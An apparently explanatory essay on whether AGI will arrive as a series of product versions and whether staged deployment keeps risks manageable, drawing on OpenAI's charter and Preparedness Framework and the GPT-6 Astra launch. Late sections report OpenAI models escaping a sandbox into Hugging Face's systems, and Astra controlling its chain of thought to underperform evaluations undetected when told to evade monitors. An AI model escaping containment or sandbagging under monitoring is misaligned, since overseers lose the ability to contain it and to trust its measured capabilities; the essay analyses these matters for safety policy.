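# Whether AGI will arrive as a series of product versions, and whether staged deployment keeps its risks manageable

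## What AGI, model versions and staged deployment mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing, planning, diagnosis and programming. Some of the people trying to build it expect it to arrive as a series of product versions, each somewhat stronger than the last, rather than on a single day. They argue that this keeps the risks manageable, because people can use each version to find out what goes wrong, fix it, and apply what they learned to the next. Critics answer that the step from one version to the next may be too large to learn from, or that the first serious failure may leave nobody able to fix anything. The words "AGI", "version" and "gradual" each have more than one meaning in this dispute.

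### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". A system that only matches human performance does not meet this definition. The Charter does not list jobs or set a cut-off for "most", so two people can look at the same system and the same labour statistics and disagree about whether it qualifies.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory, each counting for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot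 reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to go on learning from experience. The scores date from October 2025 and cover no later model.

A system can count as AGI under one definition but not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an enormous amount of text each time it is used. A system full of such workarounds might do most paid office work, and so come close to passing the Charter's test, while scoring zero on an ability that nearly every adult has. Conversely, a system with a perfect score might fail the Charter's test, because it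 would have the general abilities of an educated adult but possibly none of a tax lawyer's training. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, since they set out to define human-level AI and leave "economy-level AI" to other work. They also doubt that money is a good measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit as AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

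The cognitive definition is also partly arbitrary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, says this one has a precise reference group and draws on a long history of test-building, but that people still had to decide how to adapt the human tests to machines and how to weight them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one choice among many and that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage, for example, would have a form of amnesia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, requires more than "most", defining AGI as human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

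The choice of definition affects when anyone could recognise AGI. A developer can run the ten-ability tests on a model before releasing it, but the Charter's test concerns work, and much of the evidence about how well a system does that work arrives only after people begin using it. The ten separate scores also make it hard to say how large the step from one version to the next is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while memory retrieval stayed at 4.

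### Models, weights and access

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Engineers train the network by feeding it examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The first and largest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights can be stored in computer files, which cost little to copy by comparison. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model or change it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

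Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A "new version" may therefore be a newly trained model or an existing model with different safeguards (the measures that limit misuse and misbehaviour). Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, belong to the service around the model and stay on the developer's computers.

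Much then depends on how outsiders get at the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar one. Four positions on it matter most when something needs repair:

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can do after release | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
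| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Change or delete the model at will | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Type requests into the developer's app or website | Monitor use, replace the model, close accounts | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software, and sometimes fine-tune | Monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
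| Download | Run, copy, modify and share the model | Publish an improved version, which people may or may not adopt | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

An application and an API are both forms of hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers the developer controls and users see only the outputs. Researchers also use the term "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane, for controlled interfaces that let a developer enforce its rules, monitor users and cut them off. With hosted access, the developer can deliver a fix to every user simply by changing the model or the filter on its own servers.

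Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open source", but most come without the training code and data that the stricter term implies. Developers cannot recall the weights once they are released. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove their own copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find the model elsewhere. Users can also fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained in, and the download does not include the developer's monitoring. A developer can instead send the weights only to approved researchers, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because people in the same circles share what they have.

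One advantage of open weights for learning from releases is that many more people can inspect the model's internals for flaws. Bengio and colleagues think this makes people more likely to find a flaw, but doesn't guarantee it. Compared with hosted access, releasing a model for download can make its faults easier to find but much harder to repair.

### Three things that "gradual" can mean

"Gradual" progress toward AGI may mean steady growth of ability in the laboratory, a succession of released versions, or widening access to one version. Any of these can happen without the others, as the history of an imaginary company shows.

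In its first year, the company's researchers improve a model a little every week, but the company releases nothing. Ability grows, but the public has no access and no versions to compare. In the second year, research stops and the company sells what it already has in three sizes: small in January, medium in May and large in September, each open to everyone from its first day. The public sees stronger and stronger versions, although ability in the laboratory has not changed. In the third year, the company withdraws the two smaller models and releases only a medical edition of the large one, which it opens to ten hospitals in spring, all hospitals in summer and everyone in autumn. Access widens that year, but ability stays the same and no second version follows.

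The second year has a real precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Meanwhile, the company researched possible harms with outside partners. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recounts that it had at first held the model back for fear of malicious use. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now considers those fears overblown but says the episode led to the company's later strategy.

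OpenAI calls that strategy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions and using lessons from each one to make the next safer. Staged release means widening access to a single version by, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "releasing models to progressively larger groups". Its purpose is to gain time between stages, which Solaiman describes as time to watch what malicious users do and to study harms. The distinction between the two practices is slightly blurred, since Solaiman classes GPT-2 as a staged release although its four sizes were four different models. The term "staged deployment" covers both.

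*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study staged deployment in very few steps, for models that can find and exploit software flaws. A public release gives the newest model to attackers and defenders at once, whereas a pre-release gives it only to defenders for a while, leaving attackers one generation behind. The paper's most recent case is Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

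Developers also deploy models internally, meaning that their own staff use a model before even a pre-release, or without the public ever getting it. The developer can learn a great deal from internal deployment, but outsiders learn only what the developer chooses, or is legally required, to disclose.

### The argument in four premises

The core of the case for staged deployment fits into one sentence of OpenAI's safety statement, which holds that in a world of continuous progress the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Spelled out, the argument that this keeps the risks of AGI manageable has four premises:

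1. AGI comes in steps small enough to learn from.
2. Each stage reveals the faults that matter.
3. What people learn from one version still holds for the next.
4. The developer can still correct or withdraw what it has released.

The premise about small steps concerns the gap in capability between what people have already used and what they get next. Steady progress in the laboratory does not guarantee that this gap is small. If the imaginary company had continued its research for three years before releasing a model, the public would have faced one very large step, even if the research had progressed smoothly. Frequent releases do not guarantee small steps either, because one release may be far stronger than the last. When a step is too large, even careful study of the old version teaches people too little about what the new one can do.

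A stage of deployment can reveal important faults only if someone encounters them during that stage, recognises them as faults and reports them, and if the damage from finding out is bearable. Who has access matters, because fifty friendly business partners are unlikely to discover how a model behaves when a skilled criminal uses it. If a stage didn't reveal an important fault, a developer that released in small steps and fully controlled its servers would have the means to repair the fault but wouldn't know it was there.

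OpenAI is most guarded about the premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Its statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A lesson can be as narrow as a list of phrasings that get past a certain filter, or as broad as a method for finding such phrasings, and there is no reason to expect both to last equally long. If lessons apply only to the version they came from, developers start from scratch with each release, and the number of earlier releases is no reason for confidence in the next one.

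Whether a developer can correct or withdraw a model depends on the kind of access it has given. A developer that hosts its model can change it or switch it off, but one that has published the weights has no control over the copies, even if it fully understands a fault. Some harm also continues after a model is withdrawn. Switching off a server does not help people whose data has already been stolen, for example. To keep risks manageable, the developer must be able to act before such lasting harm becomes too great.

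The argument depends on all four premises and on having enough time between stages. The correction time, which runs from the start of a stage until someone has noticed and repaired a fault, has to be shorter than the interval before the next stage. Suppose users take three months to run into a fault and the developer takes another two to repair it, making the correction time five months. If a new version comes out every six months, the repair is ready a month before the next one. If a new version comes out every four months, the next one still contains the fault, and by then people are also looking for new faults.

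OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement, also recognises the need for time. It calls for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and says a slower takeoff (the climb from early AGI to something far stronger) is easier to make safe. The time needed depends on the fault. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard timetable and that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A schedule that leaves ample time to patch a filter may therefore leave far too little to find out how a model affects an election or a labour market.

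## The case that AGI will come as a series of versions

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a particular moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now calls the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" (*How we think about safety and alignment*, 2025). The hope that AGI will come in steps small enough to learn from depends on some form of this view, and many people outside the company hold one. Their reasons differ, though, and some have no bearing on how large the steps will be.

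### What OpenAI predicts and what it prefers

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) places AGI in a series, describing the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Most of the text is about what the company would like to happen. OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt while the stakes are still fairly low. It wants to release weaker systems first to face fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. Someone could share these preferences and still expect AGI to arrive suddenly.

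In its 2025 statement, OpenAI predicts the gradual arrival of AGI that it had earlier said it preferred. If AGI instead came in a single leap, the company argues, developers could only rehearse for it, and they should treat today's systems with far more caution than those systems seem to deserve. OpenAI adopted iterative deployment for a world of steady progress. It thinks safety researchers disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because some expected a leap and thought the release did harm, while others expected steady progress and saw a chance to learn.

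OpenAI offers little evidence that AI will progress continuously to AGI. It points out that models have grown steadily more useful, but expecting that trend to continue all the way to AGI is an extrapolation. The first AGI would be "one point along a series" in almost any history of AI, whether every step in the series was small or the last step was very large.

So the case depends on the reasons for expecting versions to be closely spaced. The first two, that abilities arrive unevenly and that the inputs to AI grow in steps, are about the technology itself. The third is about how AI companies make money. The fourth, that the economy adopts inventions slowly, is only about the technology's effects.

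### Abilities arrive unevenly

Current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, a pattern researchers call "jagged". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI to be jagged too. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes an interview from earlier in 2026 in which he predicted a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but would still have odd weaknesses. If abilities pass the human level one at a time over several years, people will have to choose which date to call the arrival of AGI.

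*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with five levels of performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, and places the ChatGPT of the time at "emerging" on the general scale. The levels let people describe a version more precisely than "AGI" or "not AGI" does, but they aren't evidence that developers will release a system at every level, since a new model could skip one.

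In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described general ability as spread across a large and growing collection of specialised services, which he called "comprehensive AI services". One of these services would be the development of new ones. Together they could eventually do any task, but no single program would have to be an AGI, so there would be no first AGI whose arrival could be dated.

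Developers have since moved partly toward single general systems. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. At the launch, Brockman complained that programmers had spent years "painstakingly building" connections between AI and other tools, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Astra looks much more like one general worker than a catalogue of services, but it gets part of its ability from services that other people built. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, give the example of chess. Language models are mediocre players at best, but one that can run code from the internet can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. A model that learns to use software well gains the use of many programs at once, so it is less reassuring that abilities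 are scattered across them.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was for years Meta's leading AI researcher, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", The Decoder reports. He and his co-authors argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised. The Decoder also reports their example, that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect". The case that AGI will come as a series of versions doesn't depend on who is right. If LeCun is right, there is no threshold to cross, and if Hassabis is, developers may still approach that threshold one ability at a time.

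Astra's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were uneven. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks in real software, it scored 59.3% against Sol's 53.6%. Goldstuck reports both comparisons in *AI is now superior to humans*, using OpenAI's own figures.

The unevenness of AI abilities is a strong argument against a single arrival date for AGI, but only weak evidence that it will come in small steps. A single ability can be dangerous while the rest lag behind. The range of work a system can do can also change abruptly, even if every ability improves smoothly. Suppose a job requires ten abilities and a system has nine of them. It can help a person with the job but cannot do it alone. Once it gains the tenth, it can take over that job and every other job for which it lacked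 only that ability. Long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, might be such an ability.

### The inputs grow in steps

A developer needs chips, electricity and data to train a stronger model, and these take time to acquire. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that developing GPT-6 Astra involved the company's largest training run "by far" and its first on more than 100,000 specialised chips at its site in Texas (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Sites of that size take a long time to build. If ability follows computing power, and computing power grows gradually as new sites are built, then no system should suddenly be vastly more capable than the last.

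A large new building is still a large step. Franzen reports that Clark also said tests during training showed a larger gain from Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. The limit on construction means a developer cannot add ten such sites in a month, but it doesn't determine how much ability one more site will add.

Developers also improve their models without new chips, since a better algorithm can run on existing machines as soon as someone finds it. The software engineer Steve Newman cites an estimate that AI algorithms become twice as efficient every nine months, and uses it to project costs (*When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, 2023). The main novelty of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, was also a change in method rather than hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to search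 the web and use other tools while it reasoned.

Research labour is another input, and AI has begun to supply some of it. Astra is the first OpenAI model that earlier models significantly helped to supervise during training. OpenAI bases its safety strategy on gradual progress, but it said in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, the company said, the final stages would probably be fast.

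Progress in small steps is gradual, but it can still be fast if the steps come close together. If the first version takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months, the third three months, and the fifth about three weeks. Even if each version is only a little better than the last, a developer that needs five months to find and repair a fault will be far behind by the fifth.

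Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can accelerate like this, because of bottlenecks such as the cost of computing, the need to gather some kinds of data from the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Their essay's subtitle denies that any capability threshold will have sudden impacts, but they concede that they could be wrong about acceleration, and that self-improving AI might then cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy changed slowly. They call for early warning systems for this reason.

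Version names don't show the size of a step either. OpenAI could have released GPT-6 as GPT-5.7 without changing the model. According to Gizmodo, GPT-6 arrived about a year after GPT-5 and about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6. Goldstuck notes that at launch Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. A few days later Artificial Analysis issued a new edition of the index, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place at 53.

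### Releasing early pays

Training a leading model is very expensive, and developers earn the money back by selling access, which is a good reason to expect frequent releases. Developers may be right that releasing models makes people safer, but they are not neutral judges because they profit from the releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning from products already on the market "aligns well with their commercial strategy".

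A developer has an incentive to release each version only while selling access is worth more to it than keeping the model to itself. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. In a later statement, it said that it might instead, among other options, limit a model to trusted users or release "tools, systems, or technologies developed by the AI rather than ...". A customer might then buy a new drug without ever having access to the model that designed it. The company would still have a series of versions, but it would no longer release them to the public.

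Astra's release partly followed this pattern. The version that OpenAI planned for ordinary subscribers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while certain partners get the model's strongest cyber abilities. Most users will therefore learn little about Astra's most dangerous skill from using it.

### Adoption is slower than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known form of the argument from adoption. They observe that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society after the technical advances, because people first had to develop products, retrain workers, reorganise companies and settle the rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%. They expect AI to follow the same course, and conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

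Newman distinguishes AGI in the lab, one human-level system that fills an entire data centre, from AGI in the field, a thousand affordable workers that a factory can order for Monday morning. He attributes the delay between them to separate obstacles, including cost, chip supply, reliability and adoption. He considers a human-level system a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour and profoundly transformative at $1 an hour. If the cost of running a given level of AI falls tenfold every two years, as he estimated in 2023, that drop would take six years. Other obstacles could take longer to overcome. Chess programs needed about thirty years to get from passable amateur play to beating the world champion, and many industries were still using fax machines when he wrote. He concludes that a useful forecast of AGI should map the rollout rather than give a single date.

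Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In January, Ravi Kumar, who runs the IT services company Cognizant, told Fortune (2026) that most businesses had not yet done the hard work of restructuring themselves or retraining their staff for AI. His company sells help with this, so he has an interest in saying so. But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples has quickly become dated. They noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. OpenAI's launch video for Astra showed it booking a tennis court while it handled other tasks. A promotional video is weak evidence, and on the same day Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

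Even if adoption does take decades, that does not show that capability rises in small steps, because adoption could be just as slow if a laboratory built AGI overnight. Slow adoption would give society time to deal with harms that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment, but not with harms that require only a few systems. Newman points out that a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon, provided they also understood how to make and spread it. A criminal group would not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator before using them.

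Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics confuse capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people decide how much power to give AI and can keep it under human supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will usually want to. This became harder to accept in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a badly sealed sandbox is a failure of human design. But their argument requires people to be good at that design, and this sandbox's designers were among the most experienced in the world.

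### Gradual progress can still end in a decisive lead

Some people find a series reassuring because they think it prevents anyone from getting far ahead. LeCun told the Lex Fridman podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that AGI is "not going to be an event. It's going to be continuous progress". He said that breakthroughs spread fast, and that others reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, within three months without detailed information about it. In his view, knowing that something is possible persuades competitors to invest, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next. He also expects defences to keep up. If a hostile government builds a persuasive AI, that AI will have to get past each citizen's own AI assistant, which will treat it as spam.

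LeCun also argues for correcting faults along the way, and compares AI to turbojets. Engineers made turbojets extremely reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without ever finding a general principle that makes them safe. He expects people to improve the guardrails on AI the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that knowledge spreads. They estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones, and thought no country would have a lasting advantage in inventing new models.

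OpenAI was less confident. In the same 2023 text that places AGI on a continuum, it warned that an autocratic regime with "a decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm to the world. Gradual progress can still produce such a lead. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one always six months behind the other, and their systems double in some useful ability every four months. The leader's system is then about 2.8 times as able as the follower's. If AI speeds up research until the doubling time is one month, the same six-month delay makes it 64 times as able, even though neither developer made a sudden leap and the follower copied everything as fast as before. So the rapid spread of knowledge protects against a decisive lead only if progress doesn't accelerate too much.

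LeCun's view also gives little support to the idea that the current line of products will lead to AGI. He said at a Brown University event that today's language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, 2026). He wants systems that learn how the world works and can predict the effects of their actions. If he is right, reaching AGI will take at least one change to a different kind of machine, and the first such machine may not be a small step from the last language model.

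### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Newman predicted that AGI would have no exact arrival time like that of the first atomic bomb test, at 5:29 in the morning on 16 July 1945, and OpenAI's launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 bore him out. Fried reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." But he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. On whether this model marked the arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model".

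Brockman also told the journalists that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, according to Forlini. Some months earlier, he had said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Neither description corresponds to a measurement. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

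News outlets reported the launch of GPT-6 Astra differently. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), while Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate* pointed out that the launch materials do not formally claim that AGI has arrived. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

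OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft was originally due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, but in April 2026 the two companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical newsletter article, discusses this change alongside OpenAI's later declaration. It also notes that OpenAI had published no Astra score on GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the OpenAI test closest to the Charter's definition of AGI. A high score would not have settled whether Astra met that definition, since GDPval consists of single tasks and a job can require someone to keep track of work for months, but it would have been more relevant than a mathematics score.

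Narayanan and Kapoor warned that AI companies would have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, because their leaders had promised it and their valuations might depend on it. They also argued that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. Brockman himself suggested that people would look back in a couple of years and identify the moment AGI arrived.

A developer has to decide who gets a model without the benefit of hindsight, so it needs a narrower test that it can apply beforehand. OpenAI applied such a test to Astra, slowing the release after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Whether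 Astra was AGI played no reported part in either decision.

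## How a staged release works

OpenAI held back Astra's strongest cyber functions because the model had crossed a threshold in the company's written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The company had no such rules in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI and its former head of policy research now disagree about whether that caution made sense.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the weights of its four versions in order of size. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out that month, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Between releases the company looked for signs of misuse, while outside partners studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

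Anyone could download each size, so OpenAI could only decide whether to publish the next one. If it had found spammers using the 355-million-weight model in June, it could have withheld the larger models, but the spammers would have kept the one they had. In most staged releases today, the developer hosts the model instead.

In its 2025 safety statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a system it had treated with "outsized caution", an approach it linked to the belief that AGI would arrive in a leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the discussions about how to release the model, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that the expectation of a leap had played no part in the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each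 step, so in his view it was already practising iterative deployment.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement made concerns look alarmist and implied that people needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage seems to be right about the history, since OpenAI's release of GPT-2 fits its current description of iterative deployment. The lack of misuse does not show that looking for it was a mistake, since nobody knew the result beforehand. Suppose a delay costs a developer $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger proved real. The delay is worth it if the chance of danger is above one in a thousand. A developer that waited until the chance was one in ten would be accepting an expected loss of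 $10 billion to save $100 million. GPT-2 could not have done harm on that scale, so it is less clear that nine months was the right delay. But how much evidence a developer should demand before slowing down depends on how bad the harm could be.

Thresholds are meant to keep harmful abilities from reaching the public before anyone has dealt with them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could allow this to happen.

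### The High and Critical thresholds

A developer that sets a capability threshold commits to act when a model reaches a given level of capability, even if no one has yet used it to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

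| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
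| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it from theft while developing it. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the company must also have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. For a High rating in cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company.

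OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical capability level, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, and it committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

OpenAI had to act on the commitment in August 2026. On the 7th, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but continued some Astra training and testing that met the controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards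 sufficient.

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a written standard for Critical safeguards. The company could answer that Astra's Critical rating was still only a possibility, or that the August controls were the standard. Within 25 days, OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version. It judged Astra by the definitions in that version. In May 2026 it added a separate document about its legal duties, which calls the framework "the foundation" of how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

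The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and called the Critical one "extremely high". It also pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automated their work, in which case a threshold based on automation would come too late. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after the commentary. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only in February 2026.

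At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends whether to release a model, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process. Other developers have similar rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and to test models at stated times, such as during training, before deployment and after it. They do not include a minimum length for each stage of a release.

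### From the laboratory to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. External deployment can also happen in stages, with the developer giving more people access at each one.

Researchers first test the model internally in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company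 can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The model must then pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend, before employees can use it for ordinary work. Once they do, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, staff check whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past programming jobs to see how it would behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in one such simulation, of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

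A staged release depends on how well the developer can see what the model is doing, which became harder with Astra. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. A model that did this without being told to might appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which people asked for evasion, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall. When a model might be hiding its abilities, the Preparedness Framework lets staff either find a way to draw out its real performance or assume a cautious upper limit on those abilities.

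Outside evaluators can look for problems the developer has missed. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave versions of the model to more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries over several months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) study models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the organisations may see source code, training data and monitoring systems.

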